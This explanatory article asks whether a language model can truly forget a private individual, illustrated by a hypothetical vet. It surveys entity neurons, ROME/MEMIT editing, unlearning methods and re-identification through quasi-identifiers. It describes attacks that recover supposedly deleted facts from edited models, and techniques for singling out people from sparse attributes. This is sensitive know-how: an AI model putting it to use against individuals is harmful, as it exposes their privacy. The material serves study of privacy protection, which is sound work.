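There is some evidence that a description of a person could activate that person's neuron to some extent. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. A neuron for Trump also responded weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. So a neuron that starts with a name can come to respond to related phrases. An experiment could fairly easily test how strongly ordinary descriptions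 activate a person's neuron, and whether suppressing it would then stop the model from answering.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per person

Recent work suggests that most individual neurons have one main role. Many researchers used to think that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make a neuron for one person a rare exception. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) likewise found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, although some have several. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

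These findings concern how many concepts a neuron represents, but a developer who wants to erase Varga needs to know how many neurons represent a person. Even if one neuron represented only Obama, the model could have dozens of others that help it recall facts about him. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, but that there are usually many of them.

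Knowledge of a person may be harder to isolate in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number required still grew. The study didn't look at particular people, but if recalling a person follows the same trend, each neuron will account for less of that recall in a large model than in a small one.

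The results for athletes in Pythia are consistent with this. Nanda and colleagues could not trace the lookup of an athlete's sport to specific neurons, or even to a single layer. They ruled out the simplest mechanism, in which a neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly outputs everything the model has learned about him. An entity cell resembles that mechanism, except that later layers do much of the retrieval. The two studies used different models and different people, so both can be right.

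### Representations that people share

A model can also tell people apart without having a dedicated component for any of them. Similarly, a map gives each town its own coordinates on two shared axes, so deleting the latitude axis would affect every town.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found something similar in five models. They took each model's internal vectors for entity mentions in about 160,000 sentences and checked whether vectors for the same entity lay close together and apart from those for other entities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.9.

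The vectors needed few dimensions for this. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, but compressing them to 20 numbers lowered the score by only 3%. Separation was best about a fifth of the way through the layers. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start, but were separated by context by layer 8.

The compression method chose the 20 dimensions that best separated the entities, so this result alone shows only that the information is available. The researchers therefore inserted the vector for one of two entities into a multiple-choice question and asked Llama-2-13B which entity the vector represented. With vectors from early layers, the model answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can use at least some of this information.

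If the model represents Varga as a point in a shared space, a developer can't delete her by deleting a dimension. The developer would have to change how the model maps her name to that point or how it uses that point. Either change may affect people at nearby points, who probably include other vets in the region.

Names that look very different also weaken the grouping. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also been called Taugrés, and for entities whose names vary this much, Llama-2-7B scored only about 0.5. Across versions of a sentence that differed only in the name used for an organization, the model gave its most common answer 71% of the time when the names were similar, but 39% when they were very different. A developer who changed the model's response to "Ilse Varga" could therefore leave its response to her former surname unchanged.

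Some representations are shared even more widely. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions. In Gemma 2, they found one direction that is active mainly for entities the model can recall facts about, and another that is active mainly for entities it can't. Both directions show this pattern across basketball players, films, cities and songs.

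These directions affect what the model says. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. In another example, it declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction seems to work by weakening the later steps that retrieve a person's attributes. The researchers found the directions in the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

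Refusal training may therefore teach the model to activate the "unknown" direction after Varga's name, so that it declines to discuss her while the facts remain in its weights. These experiments did not test whether refusal training works this way, but that would fit the finding that correct answers stay fairly probable after such training.

### What a celebrity has and a country vet may lack

A model can't have an entity cell for everyone. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons (Neuron Persona Library, *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*), while English Wikipedia alone mentions more than 7 million entities (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025, *LMEnt*). Even if every neuron represented only entities, there would be only one neuron for every 16 entities. Larger models have more neurons, but they also learn about more people, and they need neurons for grammar, arithmetic and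 everything else.

The model has read little about Ilse Varga, so it may not have formed a dedicated representation of her. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and tracked which entities each passage mentioned. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text, but only 7.4% of questions overall. They also learned facts better from passages that named the entity. A newspaper report about "the vet by the station" would therefore contribute less to a representation of Varga than one that used her name.

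Studies of how models represent people tend to leave out someone like Varga. Sakata and colleagues excluded entities with fewer than five mentions. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They would have discarded Varga if the model had memorized only her bankruptcy.

In Cammarata's work on image models, smaller networks had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many specific cars. By analogy, a language model might represent Varga through neurons for vets, for her region and for Hungarian-sounding surnames, and develop a more specific neuron only if it had enough capacity and its training data mentioned her often enough. Image models may be a poor guide to language models, but the limited number of neurons also supports this guess.

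A model can have a dedicated representation of a celebrity, but only in a limited sense. Qwen2.5-7B has a neuron with a strong and specific effect on recall about Obama, but the experiments don't establish that everything the model can say about him depends on it. The model probably has no part so specific to Varga. It more likely represents her through a combination of parts, each of which is also used for other vets, other residents of her town or other people called Varga.

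## Editing or silencing the part that stands for the person

A developer can change what the model does with Ilse Varga's name without finding an entity cell for her. Some layers have to turn whatever combination of neurons represents her into facts, and a developer can edit the weights of those layers directly. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

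### How a layer looks up a fact

Meng and colleagues first had to find the right layers. They used causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Give the model a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal vectors. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise in the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

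Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP blocks mattered much more than attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

The researchers concluded that these MLP blocks work like a lookup table. The key, k, is the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer at the last token of a name. A matrix W, which holds the vectors that the neurons add to the output, turns the key into a value, v = Wk. The value for "Ilse Varga" would carry facts about her, and later layers would pick out the one that answers the question.

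### Changing the value for one name

ROME chooses a new value v\* for Varga's key k\* and changes W so that the key now leads to that value. To compute k\*, it averages the key over 50 short random texts followed by her name. To find v\*, it adjusts the block's output until the model gives the desired answer, with a KL penalty that discourages other changes in how the model describes her. The new matrix is:

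W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. It helps to limit the damage to other facts. The term added to W has rank one, which means that it can only ever add some multiple of a single vector, the correction v\* − Wk\*. Multiplying W_new by any other key k gives the size of that multiple:

W_new k = Wk + s(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

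For Varga's own key, s is 1 and the model gets the full correction. Suppose that a layer had only two neurons and that C made no difference. The keys in this table are invented:

| Text | Key | Share of the correction, s |
|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Varga" | (3, 4) | 1 |
| "the veterinarian Ilse Varga" | (3, 3.5) | 0.92 |
| "the vet in that town who was born in 1971" | (4, −2) | 0.16 |
| The name of another vet | (4, −3) | 0 |

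The method applies nearly the full correction to a longer phrase that ends in her name and none to another vet, as it should. But it applies very little to the description, although the description refers to the same woman. It would apply more if the description's key were closer to (3, 4), so the outcome depends on how the model processes descriptions.

ROME did very well on the tests it was built for. Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-J one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. The model still preferred the right answer for similar subjects 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing.

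However, the edits worked in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits. A lookup table would behave this way, because the second sentence starts from "Seattle" and so produces a different key.

A developer with many requests would need to make many edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their version, MEMIT, computes one update for a whole batch:

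Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the names in the batch, R contains the correction for each, and C₀ sets how strongly the update protects existing facts. MEMIT finds the best compromise among all the keys, whereas ROME forces an exact new value for one. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% after applying ROME 10,000 times in a row.

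MEMIT remains a standard method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods of its type. But MEMIT computes its keys from names. Meng and colleagues note that it must handle "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

### When a description reaches the edited layer

Suppose a developer edits the value for "Ilse Varga", and a user then asks whether the vet in that town who was born in 1971 went bankrupt. This description ends in "1971" rather than "Varga", so the edit can affect the answer only if, before the edited layer, the model turns the description into nearly the same internal vector that the name would produce. Otherwise the key doesn't match, and the edited weights behave almost as they did before.

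Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured when models work out whom a description refers to. They used questions that depend on an unnamed person or thing. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The researchers took the model's vector at the end of the description ("Imagine"), inserted it into a separate prompt for a description, and checked whether the model described Lennon. The table covers questions the models answered correctly.

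| Model | Layers | Cases where the vector revealed the unnamed entity | Average layer where it first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 |

These layers are close to the ones that developers edit. ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, and MEMIT stops at layer 8. If other models of this size behave like Pythia, a description would often produce the person's representation early enough for at least part of a MEMIT edit to affect it, but if they behave like Llama, the representation would often form too late. A description would be even more likely to bypass a silenced entity cell, which is in a still earlier layer. The comparison is rough because no model appears in both sets of experiments, and a vector may contain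 an entity before this method can detect it.

If a model identifies the person in a description only in its later layers, it can't retrieve a fact that only the early layers hold. Biran and colleagues found evidence of this in questions that models got wrong even though they could answer each half separately. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. With the best choice of layers, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. So a description gets around an edit to an early layer only if later layers can also supply the fact. That seems possible, since the models usually arrived at the final answer in their middle and upper layers.

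Written reasoning could change this, because a name the model writes down would pass through an edited layer just as it would through a silenced neuron. Reasoning might therefore make an edit more effective when a prompt describes a person without naming them, even though it also makes the model better at identifying people. This inference is untested, but a simple test would be to edit facts about named people, then ask for those facts using descriptions, with and without written reasoning.

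Varga's case is harder than the ones Biran and colleagues studied. They chose entities that had many entries in the database Wikidata and could each be identified from a single clue. To identify Varga, a model would have to combine her birth year, town and profession, which may take more layers or may not work at all without written reasoning. The researchers also discarded questions that a model could answer from only part of the description, to rule out shortcuts. But a direct association between Varga's attributes and her bankruptcy would be such a shortcut, and editing the key for her name would probably leave it in place.

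### An overwritten answer can still be in the model

An edit can also leave traces of the old answer when the question does use the name. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of a fact it had learned. The paper allowed an attacker 20 candidate answers and counted the fact as recovered if one was right.

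Some attacks read candidate answers from the model's intermediate layers, which requires access to its weights. The best of these recovered 38% of the facts. Another attack, which doesn't need the weights, collected answers to automatically reworded questions and recovered 29%. MEMIT did worse on a second set of facts, where reading the intermediate layers recovered 89%.

The right answer often became probable in the middle of the model and then disappeared before the end. This is consistent with the edit adding a correction that outweighed the old fact while other parts of the model still supplied that fact.

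With twenty guesses, a model can get some facts right by chance. A list of 20 years would probably include 2009 even if the model had never read about Varga. Under a stricter limit of one guess, one attack succeeded 18% of the time, though some of those successes may also have been lucky.

Patil and colleagues also tried more thorough edits. When they removed the answer from the intermediate layers as well as the output, the best attack on those layers recovered only 2.4% of the facts, but the rewording attack still recovered 28%. Including reworded questions in the edit didn't help unless the attacker used exactly the same wordings. A much stronger edit did help, but it lowered accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 percentage points.

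Those facts were harmless and well known, but *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) used 288 sentences with real email addresses that GPT-J had memorized from its training data. The method selects neurons that respond strongly to the prompt and also make the rarest parts of the address more probable. It then changes the output vectors of those neurons until these parts rank low among the possible next tokens.

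They erased half of the addresses and checked whether the model could still reproduce the other half:

| Method | Removal score (0 to 100) | Other addresses the model could still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one part of the MLP blocks | 55.6 | 1.7% |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 88.2 | 58.1% |
| REVS | 97.2 | 69.0% |

A removal score of 100 means at least one essential part of every address had fallen out of the model's 100 most likely next tokens. REVS scored close to 100, but the model also lost about three in ten of the addresses it was supposed to keep. That might be acceptable for email addresses, which few people want a model to recite, but it would be a serious problem if the lost facts were useful.

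REVS is also a poor fit for Varga's request. An email address contains rare pieces of text that a developer can target, whereas "2009" and "bankrupt" are common words that the model needs for many other purposes. Making the model less likely to output a string also doesn't remove its knowledge of who a description refers to.

### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

Causal tracing shows which parts of a model carry a fact while it answers a question, but not where the weights store that fact, because a layer may only pass on information from elsewhere. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, which found that the tracing results for a fact need not predict which layer is best to edit.

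This need not contradict the ROME experiments, where edits worked best, on average over many facts, in roughly the layers that tracing had identified. A pattern in the averages may not hold for each fact. Meng and colleagues also suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, successfully editing a layer to supply a new answer doesn't show that the layer supplied the old one.

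Ko and colleagues therefore used a second test, a weight transplant. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, on profiles of invented people, then copied parts of the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying only the MLP weights restored 79% of the improvement that came from copying both the MLP and attention weights. Copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap, but the MLP weights evidently hold more of the knowledge. The largest gains came from layers 8 to 15.

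The researchers next looked for weights that a developer could change without harming the model's vision. For each person, they compared the weights that mattered for personal questions, such as where the person lives, with those that mattered for visible details, such as hair colour. The two sets overlapped least in the MLP blocks of the language model.

Their unlearning method, PAVA, changes only the MLP blocks in the quarter of the layers that tracing ranks highest. It applies NPO to questions about the person and has no retain set. To limit the damage, it trains the model to keep its old answers about clothing, hair and background in the same photos. In the main test, the questions came with a photo and did not give the person's name. Another model judged whether each answer contained any correct fact. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

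| Method | Forgetting 5% of people: those people | Others | Forgetting 10% of people: those people | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84 | 83.4 | 89 | 82.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 40 | 61.2 | 54 | 55.0 |
| NPO | 60 | 73.5 | 68 | 64.2 |
| PAVA | 36 | 74.9 | 73 | 78.4 |

With 5% of the people to forget, PAVA removed the most knowledge about them and did the least damage to knowledge about others. With 10%, it still did the least damage but removed less than the other two methods. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, with 5% to forget, PAVA lowered the score from 80 to 62, no further than NPO did, but PAVA preserved more knowledge about other people.

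The choice of layers mattered. Without the training on visible details, changing the highest-ranked MLP layers of Qwen2.5-VL lowered the score for the people to be forgotten to 50 and kept the score for others at 76.8. Changing attention layers lowered the score for the people to be forgotten only to 74. Changing randomly chosen MLP layers broke the model, and both scores fell below 1. Tracing was a useful guide, although it selected a band of layers for a whole group of people, not the best layer for each fact.

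PAVA also withstood a relearning test fairly well. When the model was fine-tuned on some of the forgotten people, its score for the rest rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 after NPO and 19.7 after gradient ascent. But the model had learned about all these people through fine-tuning, and Ko and colleagues warn that knowledge of real people, repeated across many web pages, may be less localized. They also didn't compare PAVA with a model that had never seen the profiles, so some of the remaining 36% could be lucky guesses.

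Ko and colleagues' tracing results are relevant to descriptions too, because a photo, like a description, can identify someone without a name. In LLaVA, names had their main effect in the MLP blocks of layers 0 to 5. Faces had theirs in layers 7 to 12, because the model needed several layers to process the photo first. To unlearn the answers, the researchers changed one set of layers for questions with names and another for questions with photos. A developer who changed only the layers for names could leave the model able to answer questions with photos. Written descriptions may also need their own set of layers, but the researchers did not trace descriptions.

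### Suppressing a person's direction

Instead of editing facts one by one, a developer can try to suppress the pattern that the model produces whenever it deals with a particular person. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. Their method, ERUF, has three stages:

1. Find the person's direction. Run the model on many questions about the person and on questions about other people, and record the MLP activations. After rescaling, subtract the average for the other people from the average for this person.
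2. Suppress the direction while the model is running. The method splits an internal vector into a part that lies along the direction and a part that does not, and weakens only the first.
3. Train the model to behave this way without the extra step. The training data consists of questions that triggered the suppression, the replies that the model then gave, and its original replies. The model learns to prefer the suppressed replies.

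The second stage leaves most text alone because its strength depends on how well a vector matches the direction:

strength = σ(1.6(z − 3))

Here σ is the same function as in NPO, and z is how many standard deviations the match is above its usual level. The suppression is at 4% of full strength when z = 1, 50% when z = 3, and 96% when z = 5.

The third stage also penalizes the original answer and the tokens of the person's name, and is designed to keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged. Its training updates an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes only the attention part of the model. But Ko and colleagues found most of the knowledge about people in MLP weights, and in their experiments changing attention layers removed little of it. If the same is true of the models in the ERUF tests, the adapter may change how the model retrieves facts about a person without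 removing them from its weights.

The main tests used ten famous singers and rappers and the band Queen. Mahmood and colleagues tried to recover them from Llama-3.1-8B with indirect questions, including ones that used nicknames, descriptions, clues about related works or other languages. They counted a person as recovered if the reply named the person or contained enough associated keywords, or if the model assigned a high enough probability to associated tokens.

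| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% |
| Opt-Out | 54.4% |
| LUNAR | 70.2% |
| ReGLU | 72.1% |
| SimNPO | 74.6% |
| ERUF | 20.2% |

Three of the four other methods had a higher recovery rate than the original model. LUNAR and ReGLU also act on internal representations, so acting at that level is not enough by itself. None of the four was tuned specifically to resist such questions.

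The results for questions that leave out the name are the most relevant to Varga:

| Type of question | Recovery before | Recovery after ERUF | Replies naming the person before | Replies naming the person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 69.7% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| Clues about related works or people | 79.0% | 15.5% | 37.9% | 9.1% |
| Hidden name with context | 40.0% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
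| Indirect clue, reply in another language | 84.5% | 32.8% | 38.3% | 12.0% |

This is good evidence that suppressing a direction can affect more than the name. But the improvement for descriptions is smaller if one counts only replies that name the person. Those replies became about half as frequent, while the broader recovery score fell by more than two thirds. That score includes the probability of tokens linked to the person, and ERUF trains the model to make name tokens less probable, so part of the drop may reflect the training target more than a loss of knowledge.

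Independent questions also gave mixed results. Four of the musicians also appear in RWKU, the test built around famous real people. On its ordinary questions, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell from 0.74 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.60. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score was still 0.80.

### Models that stop using the name

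A model may stop naming a person but become more likely to produce words associated with that person. Mahmood and colleagues tested for this by summing the probabilities of such words over the first ten tokens of a reply, then dividing the total after unlearning by the total before. A ratio above 1 means the words became more probable. They treat the ratio as an indirect measure of internal activation, although they calculate it from the model's output probabilities.

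| Model after ERUF | Replies that name the person | Ratio for associated words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0% | 6.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.0 |

In the last three of the six models, the associated words became three to eleven times as probable as before, though all six would pass a test that checked only for names. With another method, ReGLU, Llama 8B named the person in only 1.5% of its replies, but the associated words became 13.1 times as probable.

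The result also depended on the settings. In a separate check on Llama 8B, the researchers made the suppression start at a lower threshold and increase more steeply. The model still rarely named the person, but the average ratio rose from 0.06 to 9.8. Stronger suppression therefore does not always mean better forgetting, and a developer using ERUF would have to check the result for each model and setting.

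Scores on most of the eight general tests barely changed, but they fell by about four percentage points on two. The method also sometimes suppressed musicians it was supposed to leave alone. Mahmood and colleagues state that their results do not guarantee permanent deletion, and that further fine-tuning or a broader search for prompts might recover more.

ERUF would probably be harder to use for Varga than for Taylor Swift. The researchers turned between 12 and 109 facts about each subject into thousands of questions, and they stress that the questions about each person need to be varied. A model may hold only a handful of facts about Varga, and much of what distinguishes her from a group of singers would also apply to other vets. To find a direction more specific to her, the developer would have to compare her with people who share her profession, region and age. But the more of these attributes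 the comparison group shares with her, the less the direction will reflect them, and a description of her would use those same attributes.

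## How a few shared attributes single out one person

A description of Ilse Varga may fit only her, even if she shares each attribute in it with thousands of other people. Such attributes are called quasi-identifiers, and the people who fit a given combination of them form its anonymity set. If Varga is the only person in the set for her birth year, town and profession, anyone with a list of local vets and their ages can identify her from the description, whatever a developer has done to the model.

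### Bits of identifying information

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. If a fraction f of the population has an attribute, learning that someone has it provides log2(1/f) bits. Varga's country has 10 million people, and halving that number about 23.3 times leaves one, so it takes about 23.3 bits to single someone out.

One person in 250 lives in Varga's town. Suppose that one in 80 was born in 1971 and that one in 2,000 is a vet, which makes 5,000 vets in the country. If these attributes are independent of one another, their bits add up:

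| Known about Varga | Bits | Other people expected to fit | Chance that nobody else fits | Chance that a random pick from those who fit is Varga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 6.3 | 125,000 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Birth year and town | 14.3 | 500 | about 0% | 0.2% |
| Birth year, town and profession | 25.3 | 0.25 | 78% | 88% |
| The same, plus sex | 26.3 | 0.125 | 88% | 94% |

The last two columns use formulas from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. If n is the population and p is the fraction of people with all the attributes, then:

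chance that nobody else fits = (1 − p)^(n−1) ≈ e^(−np)

chance that a random pick is right = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

The probability p that a random person has a given birth year, town and profession is 1 in 40 million. In a population of n = 10 million, the expected number of other people who match, np, is therefore 0.25, and the chance that nobody else matches is e^(−0.25), or 78%. Picking at random among everyone who matches finds the right person more than 78% of the time, because the pick is sometimes right even when someone else matches too.

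Varga's three attributes carry two bits more than the 23.3 that seemed to be enough, but the chance that someone else also fits them is still more than one in five, because the number of bits determines only the average number of matches. At exactly 23.3 bits, one other person matches on average, and the chance that nobody else does is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 29.9 bits.

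### Attributes that depend on one another

The 78% is too high because the calculation treats a five-year-old as being as likely to be a vet as a 55-year-old. The town should have about 20 vets. If the country's vets were born over a span of 45 years rather than 80, the expected number of others in the town born in 1971 is 20/45, or 0.44, and the chance that nobody else fits falls to 64%. If a veterinary school brings the number of vets in the town to 60, the chance falls to 26%.

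Correlations can also make someone easier to identify. If only a quarter of the vets of Varga's age are women, her sex provides two bits of information instead of one. In the town with 20 vets, the chance that nobody else fits her description would then rise from 64% to about 90%.

Sweeney (2000) concludes in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that the rarity of a combination of attributes generally can't be predicted from how common each attribute is. Being under 65 is common in Chicago, but one of the city's postcodes was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. In a table of twelve patients, six are White and five are women. If race and sex were independent, two or three of the twelve would be White women, but only one is. Working out how rare a combination is requires counting, or at least modelling how the attributes depend on one another.

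In 2019, Rocher and colleagues used a sample of a population to model how common each value of each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. From this model, they calculated the chance that a particular person is unique in the whole population. In US census data on 3 million people, 78.7% were unique by date of birth, area, marital status and sex, and the model's estimate was 78.2%.

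In 1997, Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, using his postcode, date of birth and sex. A later statistical model estimated a 58% chance that nobody else in the state shared those three attributes, and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the record had also stated that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have risen to 99.8%. The model also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

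### Postcode, sex and date of birth

Sweeney found, using 1990 census data, that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990, not 87%. These are the percentages of people that Golle found to be unique in the 2000 census, given their sex, location and some or all of their date of birth:

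| Known part of the date | With postcode | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Golle could not explain the gap between 61% and 87%, but suspected it came partly from the 1990 data, which gave only coarse age groups for postcodes. Sweeney's counting rule may also explain much of it. There are 4,380 combinations of sex and birth date for people aged 19 to 24 (2 × 365 × 6). If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as probably unique. But if 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% will have a combination to themselves.

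Golle instead estimated how many people have a birthday that nobody else in their group shares. If n people in a postcode have the same sex and birth year, the expected number is:

n × (364/365)^(n−1)

By this calculation, an exact birthday singles out 116 people, or 58%, in a group of 200, which was the median size for people under 50.

Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* provides another rough check on the two results. It estimates that postcode, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits. The US population is between 2^28 and 2^29, so by the formula used for Varga, between 54% and 73% of people would be unique. That range includes Golle's result but not Sweeney's, although Cook warns that the estimate assumes independence in several places.

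If people knew only Varga's birth year and location, the 0.2% in Golle's table would mean she was unlikely to be singled out. At least 90% of Americans under 50 shared their postcode, sex and birth year with dozens of other people. But adding her profession narrows the search more than adding the day and month of her birth would, since it provides about 11 bits of information rather than 8.5.

### Any attribute can identify someone

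Birth dates and postcodes are obvious things to worry about, but film ratings are less so. In 2006 Netflix published more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Singling out one subscriber takes about 19 bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how many ratings someone would have to know to find a subscriber's record:

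| What someone knows | Records they could single out |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

Films with fewer ratings are more revealing. A film that 100,000 of the subscribers rated carries 2.3 bits, while one that 500 rated carries 9.9. The bits from different films can't simply be added together, because people who like one obscure film often like similar ones.

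To identify the person behind a unique record, someone needs a second source that connects the same attributes to a name. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, sex and birth date. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the film website IMDb. They checked only a few dozen IMDb users, to respect the site's terms, and found two very strong matches. One of the matching Netflix records included ratings of political and religious films that the user had not rated on IMDb.

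It's hard to list all the attributes that could identify Varga. A model might associate her with a prize at a dog show or a letter to the local newspaper, and a standard list of personal details would include neither.

### How identification changes with the number of candidates

A method that identifies people reliably in a group of a hundred may fail in a group of a million, since more candidates mean more accidental matches. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give a formula for predicting this decline from small experiments. For example, if a method correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula predicts about 21% in a group of 10,000. They fitted it to 476 curves showing how accuracy changes with group size. When they predicted the result for a group ten times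 larger than the one measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching on attributes and about 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

Their formula has two parameters. One is entropy, the average number of bits that the known attributes carry. The other describes how much of the population has rare combinations of attributes. The second is necessary because a few people with very rare attributes can raise the average even when most people share theirs with many others.

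A popular rule of thumb says that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth and 24 bits identify anyone in Hungary, a country about the size of Varga's. The rule can fail because some combinations of attributes are more common than others. Even if the attributes carry 40 bits on average, the share of the world's population that someone could correctly identify ranges from 45% to 99%, depending on how common the rare combinations are. Varga is probably easier to identify than an average for her country would suggest, because being a country vet is fairly rare.

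### Hiding in a group of k people

Data publishers can make people harder to identify by giving less detail. *ℓ-diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, calls a table k-anonymous if each record is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on certain identifying attributes. The idea comes from work on published tables, but some guarantees for unlearning also build on it.

Suppose a statistics office publishes a table of self-employed people and their debts. Varga's row gives her town, birth year and profession, and no other row has the same three values. The office could replace the town with a county of 400,000 people and the birth year with "1966–1975". The county should have about 200 vets, of whom about 44 were born in those ten years. A reader looking for Varga would find about 44 matching rows and could not tell which is hers.

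This protection depends on the office guessing correctly what readers know. If the table also lists where each vet trained and how many children they have, a reader may know that Varga trained abroad, as one vet in 20 did, and has four children, as one in 10 do. Those two facts leave an expected 0.22 other matches, slightly fewer than the three original attributes left. The office could make those columns vaguer too, but doing this across hundreds of columns may leave little useful detail. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that k-anonymity fails completely on data like the Netflix ratings, where a reader could know about any of the films.

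It also fails when everyone in the group has the same secret. Desfontaines gives the example of a reader who knows someone's postcode and age and finds two matching records. Both list the same ear infection, so the reader learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is that person's. If the statistics office published a table of bankrupt vets, a reader who knew that Varga was in it would learn that she was bankrupt, however many rows matched her.

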